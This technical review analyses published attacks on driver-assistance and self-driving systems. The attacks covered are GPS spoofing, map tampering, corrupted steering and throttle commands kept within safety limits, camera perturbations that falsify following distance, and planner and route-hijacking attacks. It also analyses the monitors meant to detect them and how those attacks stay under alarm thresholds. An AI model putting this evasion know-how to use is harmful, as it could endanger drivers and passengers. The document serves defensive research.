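A stored map does not depend on the camera, but using it requires knowing the vehicle's position. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, can mislead even systems that combine GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors. The map may also be wrong. In *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) note that anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, and that false markings on a road could enter a map through the vehicles that collect data for updates. Even without tampering, temporary lanes at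 roadworks may not match the map for days or weeks because of update delays.

More accurate positioning can make the map route less independent of the detected lanes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation*, align an OpenStreetMap route with the lane lines that a camera detects. In their tests, this cut the average route error from 5.78 m with simulated raw GPS to about 1 m. That accuracy would allow a much tighter threshold, but a patch that bends the detected lines could also bend the alignment, and the route would then partly follow the false lane. They could also obtain routes for only 124 of 150 scenes.

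Detected lanes can also be used to check the car's positioning system. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents LD3, which applies CUSUM to the difference between the car's sideways position according to lane detection and according to the positioning system. LD3 detected all 562 simulated GPS spoofing attacks on recorded drives with no false positives, though a simultaneous attack on lane detection and positioning could in theory defeat it.

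Nobody appears to have tested the lane verifier and LaneGuard together. If their false alarms were independent, raising an alarm only when both checks flag a problem would cut a false positive rate of 12% to about 0.6%, or one false alarm every eight seconds. The combination would also miss every attack that either check misses, including painted lines that look real and drifts that stay close to the route.

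Only LaneGuard could also work on systems that no longer steer by lane lines, such as today's openpilot. The verifier would find no paint beneath a planned path, but LaneGuard could still compare the path's shape with the route. At its present threshold, LaneGuard would accept an ordinary highway lane change, in which the path moves 3.6 m sideways over 100 m or more, even if an attacker had caused it.

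## Steering and throttle attacks that stay inside safety limits

LaneGuard needs a map to detect a wrong path. Production driver-assistance systems cap how hard the car may steer, accelerate or brake, whatever the reason for the command, and these caps use neither a map nor a camera image. An attack that stays below the caps can still cause a crash, and researchers have measured how often this happens in simulation.

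### What the limits are for

In *Safety*, comma.ai limits how quickly openpilot may change the car's trajectory and requires that the driver be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The company bases its limits on the standards ISO 11270 for steering and ISO 15622 for speed control.

ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014) covers lane keeping assistance on highways. It requires that the lateral acceleration caused by the system not exceed 3 m/s². It recommends that lateral jerk, which is how fast that acceleration changes, average no more than 5 m/s³ over any half second. Steering interventions must not decelerate the car at more than 3 m/s², and if the deceleration exceeds 1 m/s², the total loss of speed must not exceed 5 m/s.

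ISO says these limits are meant to let the driver use the system safely in all situations. It also says in the same document that lane keeping assistance does not prevent possible lane departures. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since July 2025.

comma.ai describes a similarly narrow purpose in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. Drivers can rely on the car not to jerk the wheel and not to keep acting once they brake, but they must never rely on it to take or maintain an action. Staying in the lane is an action of that kind.

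The same turn of the wheel has a much stronger effect at high speed, so a fixed steering limit allows more jerk as speed rises. With the wheelbase and steering ratio assumed earlier, the old OpenPilot limit of 25° per second allowed a jerk of 4.4 m/s³ at 45 mph but 9.3 m/s³ at 65 mph. When comma.ai added support for Tesla cars in 2025, it redesigned the safety code for cars that accept steering-angle commands. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the new code keeps the maximum lateral acceleration and jerk constant at all speeds.

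### One second to the lane line

Suppose a false command moves the car sideways as hard as ISO 11270 allows. The lateral acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², which takes 0.6 seconds, and then stays there. At the end of the rise, the car is 0.18 m off its path and moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. After another τ seconds, the deviation in metres is

y = 0.18 + 0.9τ + 1.5τ².

The car's sideways displacement reaches 0.735 m, the distance from a centered car to the lane line on a highway, when τ is 0.38 seconds. The whole departure takes 0.98 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for stricter limits.

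| Maximum acceleration and jerk | Time to the line, local road (0.285 m) | Time to the line, highway (0.735 m) | Deviation after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ (ISO 11270) | 0.70 s | 0.98 s | 7.3 m |
| 3 m/s² and 2 m/s³ | 0.95 s | 1.30 s | 4.9 m |
| 1 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 0.85 s | 1.31 s | 2.9 m |
| 0.24 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | 0.74 m |

Only the limit in the last row gives an average driver time to start reacting before the car leaves the highway, but it would stop the system from following most bends. At 30 m/s, a lateral acceleration of 0.24 m/s² is enough only for bends with a radius of at least 3,750 m, and ISO 11270 treats a road as straight when the radius is more than 5,000 m. The full 3 m/s² allows bends with a radius as small as 300 m at that speed, and a highway system may well need to follow them.

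The half-second averaging makes the standard looser than it appears in the first row. The acceleration can rise by 2.5 m/s² almost at once if it then stays level for the rest of the half second. The car is then 1 m off its path after 0.88 seconds, close to the 0.9 seconds that comma.ai gives. If the acceleration rises steadily instead, the car takes 1.1 seconds to drift that far.

Jerk is also a weak alarm signal. The *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* entry in Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of measures of traffic danger, rates the measure's validity as low for use while driving. It lists a target value of 0.5 g per second (4.9 m/s³) from a UN steering regulation, almost the same as ISO's figure. An alarm set at that value could go off during an evasive swerve but would miss a smooth drift out of the lane, which stays far below it.

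### Corrupted commands at risky moments

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) simulated malicious software that altered OpenPilot's throttle, brake or steering command after OpenPilot had computed it. The software did this only when the altered command would be dangerous, such as accelerating while already close to a slower vehicle. The altered commands stayed within the limits that OpenPilot's own safety checks enforce: 2 m/s² for acceleration, 3.5 m/s² for braking and 0.25° per hundredth of a second for steering changes.

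The simulated car drove at 60 mph towards a slower vehicle. A run counted as hazardous if the car came too close to that vehicle, stopped with nothing in front of it or left its lane. Of 1,440 runs, 83.4% became hazardous and 44.5% ended in a collision. In 99.7% of the hazardous runs, OpenPilot raised no alert. Its forward collision warning never sounded, because the requested braking stayed below the level that triggers it.

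The timing of an attack mattered more than the strength of its commands. When Zhou and colleagues used stronger commands at random times, for up to 2.5 seconds, only 39.8% of runs became hazardous and 22.6% raised an alert. The next table breaks down the well-timed attacks, with 240 runs for each type.

| Altered command | Hazardous runs | Collisions | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 s |
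| Braking | 96.2% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steering left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steering right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 100% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| Braking and steering | 100% | 0% | 2.8 s |

The left and right results differ because the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail on a left-hand bend, so a small push to the right was enough to cause a collision.

A simulated driver prevented only one hazard, largely because of how the researchers modelled the driver. The simulated driver reacted only to OpenPilot's alerts and to acceleration, braking, steering or speed beyond set limits, and acted 2.5 seconds later. It would therefore not react to an attack that stayed within those limits. The acceleration attack took twice the reaction time to become dangerous, and a real driver who saw the gap closing might well have braked.

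The same driver did notice stronger commands. In the acceleration attack, the driver prevented 200 of 240 hazards but created 160 new ones, for example by stopping in the middle of the lane. Collisions still fell by half. The driver prevented no steering hazards, which developed in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average.

In this simulator, a lane-position check that raised an alarm whenever the car touched or crossed a lane line would have given a false alarm about every two seconds in normal driving. The car did so 0.46 times per second on average without any attack, compared with 0.66 times per second under the well-timed attacks.

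The simulations left out emergency braking and the separate device that enforces openpilot's limits. The device would probably have made little difference, because Zhou and colleagues kept the commands within the limits it checks. They recommend that carmakers check commands at the last stage before the actuators. A device there could also make the comparison Nguyen and colleagues suggest, between each command and the software's original output. It would need a trustworthy copy of that output, but malicious software might be able to alter the copy too.

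### A lead car that seems farther away

An attack can also start earlier, by giving the planner false information. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The two studies share several researchers.

OpenPilot's network estimates the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead from the camera image, and a planner uses both to choose a speed. The attack adds a faint pattern to the part of the image that shows that vehicle, so the network overestimates the vehicle's distance. The planner then follows its normal rules and accelerates or fails to slow down. The attack runs only when the gap is already short and shrinking, and it changes the estimated distance gradually because a sudden jump would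 be easy to detect.

The simulations again used OpenPilot 0.8.9 at 60 mph, with the other vehicle 75 m ahead. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a collision.

| Safety features | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Simulated driver and command limits, emergency braking disabled | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking that uses the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking with its own camera | 48.7% |

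Emergency braking did not help when it relied on the attacked camera. When it had its own camera, it activated in every run, but the gradual change delayed it, and in almost half the runs it braked too late. The timing of the attack was again decisive. Attacks that started at a random moment, with no safety features active, caused collisions in only 3.5% of runs.

To separate the effect of the acceleration from that of the false distance, Zhou and colleagues recorded the commands produced by the camera attack and replayed them without changing the image. Emergency braking now used the true distance, and the collision rate was 34.5%, compared with 82.6% for the camera attack. Altering the throttle directly, as in the 2022 study, caused collisions in 81.9% of runs with emergency braking disabled and 20.3% with it active. Emergency braking therefore works much better against a false command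 than against a false measurement that it also relies on.

How much an alert driver helps depends on what the driver notices. In this study, the driver also watched the camera image on OpenPilot's screen and took over if the average change to the altered pixels exceeded a threshold, 15% by default. Lowering the threshold to just above 1.5% made no difference. At 1% the collision rate fell to 20.4%, and at 0.5% it fell to zero. Few people would notice such small changes. When 30 participants sat in a parked car and watched recordings on its screen, none said they would take over because of the two faintest versions of the pattern.

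The driver would benefit more from looking through the windscreen, since the attack changes only the camera image. The simulated driver reacted to an unsafe gap only when it was shorter than about one car length, which at a closing speed of 11 m/s leaves less than half a second before a collision.

Chen and colleagues varied the driver's reaction time in their tests of openpilot 0.9.7. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 53% of accidents from false distances, compared with 40% at 2.5 seconds. For false path curvature, the figures were 78% and 48%. Faster reactions helped much less with distance, perhaps because the warning or obvious anomaly that prompted the driver to react came late.

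Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a Lexus. On the road, it increased the estimated distance by 15.3 m on average. In a full test of cruise control, with the cruise speed set to 28 mph, the car approached a mock vehicle made of plastic pipe and pulled by small robots. The Lexus followed at a safe distance without the attack, but under attack it hit the mock vehicle 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the emergency braking system gave a warning.

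### Why throttle errors look ordinary

Lane edges determine whether a given sideways error is safe. The right following distance, however, changes with speed and traffic, and cruise control is supposed to close a gap that has opened up.

Suppose a car follows another at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) with a gap of 39 m, or 2.5 seconds. The driver has set the cruise speed to 60 mph, and a false distance reading makes the car accelerate at the permitted 2 m/s². After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by t² metres. It shrinks by about 6 m in the first 2.5 seconds, and the cars collide after 6.3 seconds. At impact the car is travelling at 63 mph, which is within 10% of the set speed, so the attack has neither exceeded the acceleration limit nor triggered the simulated driver's speed check.

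An attack can cause a crash without making the car accelerate. In one scenario that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the car drives at 60 mph and the vehicle 75 m ahead at 35 mph. If the car holds its speed, it reaches the other vehicle after 6.7 seconds. The throttle hardly changes, so a range or rate check on it would not flag the attack. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car must start braking at least 18 m away to avoid a collision, which leaves about five seconds for something else to detect the error.

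Normal driving is also rough enough to hide errors. When Chen and colleagues ran openpilot without an attack, the car slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s within 4.7 seconds as it approached a slower vehicle, and similar swings in speed followed. A check calibrated on such driving would need wide margins to avoid false alarms.

### Distance, speed and acceleration must agree

A better test would compare quantities that physics links. If a car closes in on another at speed c, the distance D between them must shrink by c·Δt in each time step Δt. The residual is

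rₜ = Dₜ − (Dₜ₋₁ − c·Δt).

Suppose an attack adds 15 m to the estimated distance over three seconds. At 20 frames a second, each residual is only 0.25 m, which could easily pass for noise. Over one second the residuals add up to 5 m, so a test that accumulates them has a much better chance. (A later section covers errors that are too small even for such tests.)

The result depends on where c comes from. Radar can measure relative speed without the camera. If the attacked network supplies both distance and relative speed, the two may shift together, and the vehicle ahead will appear to speed up. A check could reject impossible accelerations, but an apparent acceleration of 2 m/s² is ordinary and produces a 15 m distance error in just under four seconds.

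Another check is to compare a vehicle's estimated distance with its apparent size. A vehicle that moves from 20 m to 35 m away should look 43% narrower in the image. The attack changes pixels inside the vehicle's outline but does not shrink the outline, so a separate measurement of its width could contradict the estimated distance. Neither study tested this, and an attacker might be able to mislead the width measurement as well.

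Zhou and colleagues added simulated radar to OpenPilot, whose fusion software blends the radar and camera distances into one estimate. This reduced the error but did not prevent the collisions. If the radar correctly reads 20 m, the camera reads 35 m and both get equal weight, the estimate is 27.5 m, which is still wrong by 7.5 m. Comparing the two readings before blending them would show a 15 m disagreement and could raise an alarm.

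A check can also ask whether a command suits the situation. The 2022 study used a short list of dangerous combinations to time its attacks, and the same list could serve as a monitor:

- accelerating towards a slower vehicle when the gap is less than 2 to 3 seconds
- braking at speed when the gap is longer and not shrinking
- steering towards a lane line that is less than 0.1 m away

Such a monitor should catch most of the attacks in that study, because they started only in these situations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could weaken their attack, but they did not test it. False alarms could be frequent, because people often accelerate towards a slower vehicle just before overtaking it. Openpilot also came within 0.07 m of a lane line in one of Chen and colleagues' attack-free scenarios. The monitor would also need its own distance measurement. At 35 mph, a true gap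 of 20 m is 1.3 seconds, but a 15 m error could make it appear to be 2.2 seconds, which the monitor might accept.

Chen and colleagues tested an action-consistency check on both throttle and steering. They trained a second network on attack-free driving to predict both commands from the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the lane lines and earlier commands. The check uses CUSUM, a cumulative-sum method, to track the difference between these predictions and openpilot's commands. When the sum passes a threshold, the second network takes over until its predictions and openpilot's commands agree again.

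Under false distances, this cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, so the check must have reacted in time in nearly all of those runs. However, the second network was bad at staying in its lane, and lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. Overall, the method prevented 32.5% of accidents under false distances and 40% under false curvature. Chen and colleagues gave the second network correct sensor data throughout, assuming the car has an independent source. They report no false positive rate.

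Simple command limits did little in the same experiments. Adding them to a simulated driver changed the share of accidents prevented from 40% to 45% under false distances and from 48% to 46% under false curvature, differences of only a few runs out of 120. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 100% of accidents under false distances, compared with 19% when it shared the false data. That 100% is far above the 51% in the cruise control study, probably in part because Chen and colleagues added fixed errors of 10, 15 and 38 m as the gap shrank, while the camera attack built up its error gradually. A rate check on the estimated distance would also catch the fixed errors, because the vehicle ahead appears to jump 23 m farther away in a single step when the error goes from 15 to 38 m.

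## Attacks on agents that plan waypoints

Command limits apply after planning is complete. In agents that predict waypoints or choose among candidate paths, the neural network's output passes through a controller, and sometimes hand-written rules, before it becomes a command. An error in the plan may therefore never affect the steering, unlike in the networks described earlier that output steering directly.

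### How a plan becomes a steering command

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for agents that drive in the CARLA simulator. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine entries with open-source code. Six predict waypoints, and the other three predict only commands.

A waypoint agent first computes an aim angle, which is the direction of the planned path relative to the car's heading. A PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, then turns the aim angle aₜ into a steering command sₜ:

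sₜ = K_P·aₜ + K_I·(sum of recent aim angles) + K_D·(aₜ − aₜ₋₁),

where the three K values are fixed settings. The first term responds to a new aim angle at once, and the second grows if the angle persists. The controller can weaken or smooth a brief error, but it has no means of telling a false aim angle from a true one.

Two of the waypoint agents, NEAT and TCP, receive GPS target points along the route. If the waypoints point too far away from the next target, the agent steers by the target's direction instead. This rule works like an action-consistency check that overrides the plan rather than raising an alarm. Its reference is the target points, which a patch on the road cannot change.

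### Patches that changed the aim angle but not the steering

Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and a third agent, Rails, which outputs commands directly and uses no GPS targets. They assumed an attacker who knows the neural network but not the controller or the rules. The patches were allowed to be conspicuous, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on them, so printed patches might work less well. The tests ran in closed loop on a straight road and a right turn in one simulated town. All three agents drove both routes without errors when no patch was present.

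The first attack was meant to stop the car on the straight road, and it worked on all three agents. TCP stopped in each of three repeats, while a patch of random noise had no effect.

The second attack was meant to steer the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it miss the right turn. At first, every patch failed. On the straight road, TCP's aim angle pointed left but its steering commands did not. On the turn, the patches made the aim angles of both TCP and NEAT point less sharply right, but the steering stayed close to that of the attack-free drive. Wong and colleagues describe individual drives and give no success rates in percent. They report no steering attack on Rails.

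To find out what had absorbed the error, they switched off the agents' rules. They also bypassed the network by setting the aim angle to a constant by hand.

| Source of the false aim angle | Rules on | Rules off |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, TCP | Stays in lane | Leaves lane |
| Patch, NEAT on the right turn | Makes the turn | Makes the turn |
| Constant angle set by hand, TCP and NEAT | Stays in lane | Leaves lane |

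The last row is the clearest evidence that the GPS rule protected the car. Neither agent left its lane until the rule was turned off, even with a permanent false aim angle, which is a stronger effect than a patch is likely to produce.

The PID controller's role is less certain. Wong and colleagues suggest that it kept NEAT on course in the second row. But the same controller did not block the constant angle, so the patch's effect on NEAT may have been too weak or too brief to push it off course.

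Wong and colleagues analysed the competition's routes and found that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. Elsewhere, whether an attack succeeds depends on the road and the patch.

It would also be harder to use on a real road. LaneGuard's map route differed from the detected lane by 1.4 m on average in normal driving. A car that steers towards route points 1 m to the side of the lane centre would cross the line of a highway lane even without an attack. According to earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite, such rules can cause driving errors in normal conditions even in the simulator.

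### An alarm on the plan or on the command

On the straight road, a check on TCP's aim angle could have raised an alarm while the car stayed safely in its lane. The alarm would be correct, because there was an attack, but the right response is unclear. Braking hard would turn a failed steering attack into a successful stopping attack. A milder response, such as slowing down or alerting an operator, makes more sense, because the next patch might be somewhere the rule does not help.

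A check on the steering command would have missed the corrupted plan, since the command stayed normal until the car reached a place where the rule no longer overrode the plan. The steering could then jump from the target's direction to the false aim angle. A rate check might catch that jump, but by then the car would already be turning.

A third option is to monitor the rule. The software has both the aim angle and the angle it finally uses, so a check could measure how long the two differ, much as one could measure how long a rate limit clips the steering. The check's false positive rate would depend on how often the rule overrides the aim angle in normal driving, which Wong and colleagues do not report.

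None of these checks would help against the stopping attack. The GPS rule corrects only the direction of the path, whereas this attack pulls the waypoints towards the car. The controller slows down when waypoints are closely spaced, and the resulting brake command looks like an ordinary stop. A check could flag the attack only if it had independent evidence that the road ahead is clear.

Even then, false alarms could be frequent. In *AD²*, an agent called Interfuser drove slowly and made needless precautionary stops on a route without attacks, so it ran out of time after 74% of the distance.

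### Making a planner choose an unsafe path

Other planners start from a fixed set of candidate paths. A network scores each one using the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on this scoring step. It adds a faint pattern to the front camera image so that an unsafe candidate gets the highest score.

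Let ℓ_safe be the score of the path the planner would normally choose and ℓ_unsafe that of a dangerous one. If the attack can change any score by at most Δ, it can reverse their order only if

ℓ_safe − ℓ_unsafe < 2Δ.

A switch becomes possible with a disturbance of this size. The paper calls such a disturbance sufficient, but the scores may not move by the full Δ in the directions the attacker wants. The experiments are better evidence that the margins are small in practice.

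Bouzidi and colleagues tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The table shows the share of scenes with each outcome, first without the attack and then with it.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Collision | Leaves the drivable area | Uncomfortable acceleration or jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1% → 38% | 2% → 32% | 0% → 4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11% → 51% | 4% → 60% | 1% → 19% |
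| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 10% → 45% | 0% → 48% | 1% → 8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 8% → 26% | 1% → 10% | 1% → 43% |

These rates are more informative than the paper's headline success rate of 100%, because that figure counts any fall in a scene's overall score as a success. In one test, a randomly textured patch also reached 100% on GTRS-Aug without causing any extra collisions.

The last column shows roughly what a range check on the planned acceleration and jerk would catch. For DiffusionDrive, it would flag at most 4% of attacked scenes, so at least nine in ten of the collisions came from paths within the comfort limits. These paths were drivable and were dangerous only because of what was in the way. For GTRS-Dense, the same check would flag 43% of attacked scenes and only about 1% of normal ones. The paper does not report how many of those 43% were also collisions.

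Two of the planners, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, also score each path for collisions and for staying on the road. These scores did not protect them, because a network computes the scores from the same attacked image. Bouzidi and colleagues propose, but did not build, a non-learned filter that would check the geometry of the chosen path before the car follows it. None of the four planners has such a filter. It would need reliable positions for the road edge and nearby vehicles, preferably from a sensor other than the attacked camera.

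A second planner could serve as a reference if its design differed enough from the first's. Perturbations made for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. Some of the effect carried over between GTRS planners, where a perturbation made for GTRS-DP raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense from 6% to 10% on a smaller set of scenes.

Simulated patches were weaker than whole-image perturbations. Digitally pasting one patch onto nearby vehicles in many scenes raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 14%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9% to 11%.

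### Would the switch between plans be visible?

Even if the chosen path looks ordinary, a check could detect that it differs from the previous one. Successive plans mostly overlap in time, so the check can align them and measure the distance between the car's planned positions at each shared moment.

DERAIL's experiments do not test this, because the attack treats each scene separately and the planner produces only one plan per scene, with no later plan to compare it to. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the scoring as closed-loop, but the car's actions do not change what the planner sees next. As *BLUE* (2026) explains, a planner in NAVSIM produces one four-second path and then gets no further images. A simulated controller follows that path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

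To estimate the size of the jump, suppose the safe path goes straight and the unsafe one curves gently left with a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s², ending 4 m to the side after four seconds. The gap between them after t seconds is 0.25t² metres.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much successive plans differ in normal driving, using recorded drives with two labelled frames per second. The last column gives the paper's average for SparseDrive, a planner that also scores several candidate paths.

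| Time ahead | Gap caused by the switch | Average gap in normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 m | 0.39 m |
| 2 s | 1.00 m | 0.77 m |
| 3 s | 2.25 m | 1.41 m |

The switch is smaller than the ordinary disagreement between plans at one second ahead and only 1.6 times as large at three seconds, where many ordinary disagreements must be well above the average. Song and colleagues also found about 40% more disagreement in turns. The comparison somewhat understates how well a check could work, because the ordinary disagreement includes differences in speed as well as sideways position. A check on sideways position alone would have less noise, and plans made closer together in time would probably differ less.

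A check that measures only sideways differences would miss many of DERAIL's collisions. One part of the attack rewards driving forward fast, and removing it reduced collisions more than removing either of the other parts. For GTRS-Dense, the collision rate fell from 49% to 18%. In such a scene, the car may keep going when it should slow down. If the safe plan brakes at 2 m/s² and the unsafe one holds its speed, the two differ by 1 m after one second, entirely along the lane.

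A newer version of the benchmark includes a test, called extended comfort, that is close to the one a monitor would need. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes it as a pass-or-fail comparison of the acceleration and jerk in plans from successive frames. Bouzidi and colleagues used a score without this test. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that several planners pass it 86% to 88% of the time on images without attacks, so an alarm using the test's current thresholds would flag 12% to 14% of normal plans.

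If the attack keeps the planner on the same unsafe path, the check can detect only the initial jump, as with a steady shift in steering. A single corrupted plan does little harm. If the planner replans every 0.1 seconds, the car moves only 2.5 mm sideways before the next plan. An attacker would have to corrupt many plans in a row to cause the collisions that NAVSIM counts.

The perturbation probably determines whether those repeated attacks would produce one jump or many. DERAIL normally computes a new one for each scene and, like the attack by Chernikova and colleagues, rewards errors to the left and right equally, so successive plans could flip from side to side. A single perturbation used for all scenes might give steadier plans. In a comparison on part of the data, it still caused collisions in 35% of scenes for DiffusionDrive and 45% for GTRS-DP, compared with 44% and 54% when each scene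 got a new perturbation.

Planners that stay closer to their earlier plans would allow a tighter threshold. Song and colleagues' planner, MomAD, finds the candidate nearest to the previous plan and combines it with information from earlier plans to produce new candidates. This reduced the average disagreement by about 5% overall and 20% in turns. A successor, *MomADv2* (2026), reports a further reduction of 6.6%.

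Neither result shows how these planners behave under attack. MomAD still picks the highest-scoring new candidate, so the step that DERAIL exploits remains. Its memory might resist a brief attack, but it could also spread a switch over several plans. That would remove the jump that a consistency check relies on, as a rate limit on steering would.

### Corrupting only some of the frames

*AD²* attacked two waypoint agents, Interfuser and Transfuser, while they drove in closed loop on a 1.1 km route with dense traffic in CARLA. Both agents use cameras and LiDAR, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The first attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added patterns that object detectors mistake for objects, and the third added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference.

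The simulation ran at 20 frames a second. The attacks affected every frame, every 4th frame (five times a second) or every 11th (about twice a second). The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
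|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Only blur became steadily less harmful as fewer frames were attacked. The other rows are erratic, and in some of them Interfuser scored higher with the attack than without it. Chance plays a large part, because the scores seem to come from single drives. Transfuser's 36, for example, is exactly the score for a completed route with two vehicle collisions (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). The individual cells are therefore weak evidence. The overall pattern is clearer, since corrupting about two frames a second lowered Transfuser's score in all six rows, to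 between 22 and 60.

Most of this damage happened inside the lane. With every 4th frame blurred, Transfuser had three collisions but averaged 13 cm from the lane centre, compared with 23 cm without an attack. Blurring every frame raised the average to 1.47 m. A check on lane position could have caught the continuous attack but would probably have missed the intermittent one.

Interfuser's errors would have been even harder to spot. In all five drives where it scored 70, it finished the route without a collision but ran one red light. Running a red light takes no unusual steering or throttle, so range and rate checks would not flag it.

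Interfuser generally lost less performance than Transfuser. The study attributes this to a safety controller that applies constraints before the agent issues its commands. The controller uses the network's map of surrounding objects, so it depends partly on the attacked cameras. When every frame was blurred, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route.

The detector in *AD²* uses images, not actions, and the study does not report the waypoints or commands from these drives. If each corrupted frame changed the plan noticeably, a check comparing successive plans would have had a jump to detect about every half second, even under the least frequent attack. The controller could still have smoothed those jumps before they reached the steering.

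## Steering a car onto another route through small errors

Most of the attacks described so far end in a crash, a needless stop or a lane departure, so there is a wrong movement to check for. By contrast, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed JackZebra, the attack in *Beyond Crash*, to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chose while the car stays in its lane, obeys traffic lights and drives smoothly. A robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city might notice nothing until the car stops.

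### A display on the vehicle ahead

The attacker drives in front of the target car with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. The screen shows one of a few prepared patterns, each of which shifts the target's planned path in a particular direction. A rear-facing camera records how the target responds. If the target turns less than the attacker wants, the screen switches to a pattern with a stronger effect, and if it turns too far, to one that steers it back. Unlike a printed road patch, the screen can correct one pattern's error with the next, so no single pattern has to work perfectly.

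Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the car's driving network, or one that behaves similarly, but has no access to its live output or its planned route. They tested the attack in CARLA on 13 ordinary routes. For each, they defined three attack routes, with one, two and three intersections. Each attack route took a different direction from the ordinary one at every intersection. A hijack succeeded if the car came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

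The two agents were SimLingo, which builds on a language model, and TCP. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes with each.

| Intersections | Average route length | Successful hijacks, SimLingo | Successful hijacks, TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 m | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 135 m | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 175 m | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The failures are a poor measure of how well the agents resist the attack, because Sun and colleagues attribute most of them to simulator crashes, to red lights and traffic that separated the two vehicles, and to roads too narrow for the manoeuvre. Wong and colleagues also tested TCP and could not steer it out of its lane, because a GPS-based rule overrode the false plan. Either the version Sun and colleagues tested lacked that rule, or the rule failed against a display that stays in view through the whole turn.

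On average, the cars followed more than 91% of the attack route, even though their steering matched the attacker's intended changes of direction only 73% of the time for SimLingo and 79% for TCP. The feedback evidently made up for many of the mismatches.

These routes are short for an attack meant to take a passenger across a city. The 77% success rate over three intersections is equivalent to about 92% per intersection. If that rate held, the attack would succeed over ten intersections about 42% of the time. Heavy rain blurred the display on one route, and a low sun changed its colours in another test. In each case, the car followed only 55% of the attack route.

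The physical test used DonkeyCar, a platform for small robot cars. The following car was set to drive straight ahead, so it had no planned turn to return to. The test shows that a screen can pull a small car off a straight line, but not that it can override the navigation plan of a full-size car at a real intersection and normal speed.

### Smoother than ordinary driving

Sun and colleagues tested how conspicuous the attack is by comparing SimLingo under attack with SimLingo following navigation instructions along the same routes. The first three rows show the average, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

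| Measure | Normal driving | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Path curvature | 3.47 (0.20–36.79) | 2.89 (0.51–9.17) |
| Hard braking (over 3 m/s²) | 97 (19–300) | 44 (19–89) |
| Steering reversals | 0.20 (0.01–0.64) | 0.19 (0.06–0.32) |
| Red lights run | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Stop signs run | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first three rows lack units, and some of the figures are impossible if read literally. A curvature of 3.47 per metre would give a turning radius of 29 cm, while 3.47 degrees per metre would give about 17 m, which is reasonable for a city turn. No car brakes hard 97 separate times in 175 m, so the count is probably of simulation steps. At 20 steps a second, 97 steps would be about five seconds of hard braking.

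All three ranges under attack lie inside the normal ones, though the paper's text mistakenly states the reverse. Any upper limit on one of these measures that flagged a hijacked drive would therefore also flag at least one normal drive.

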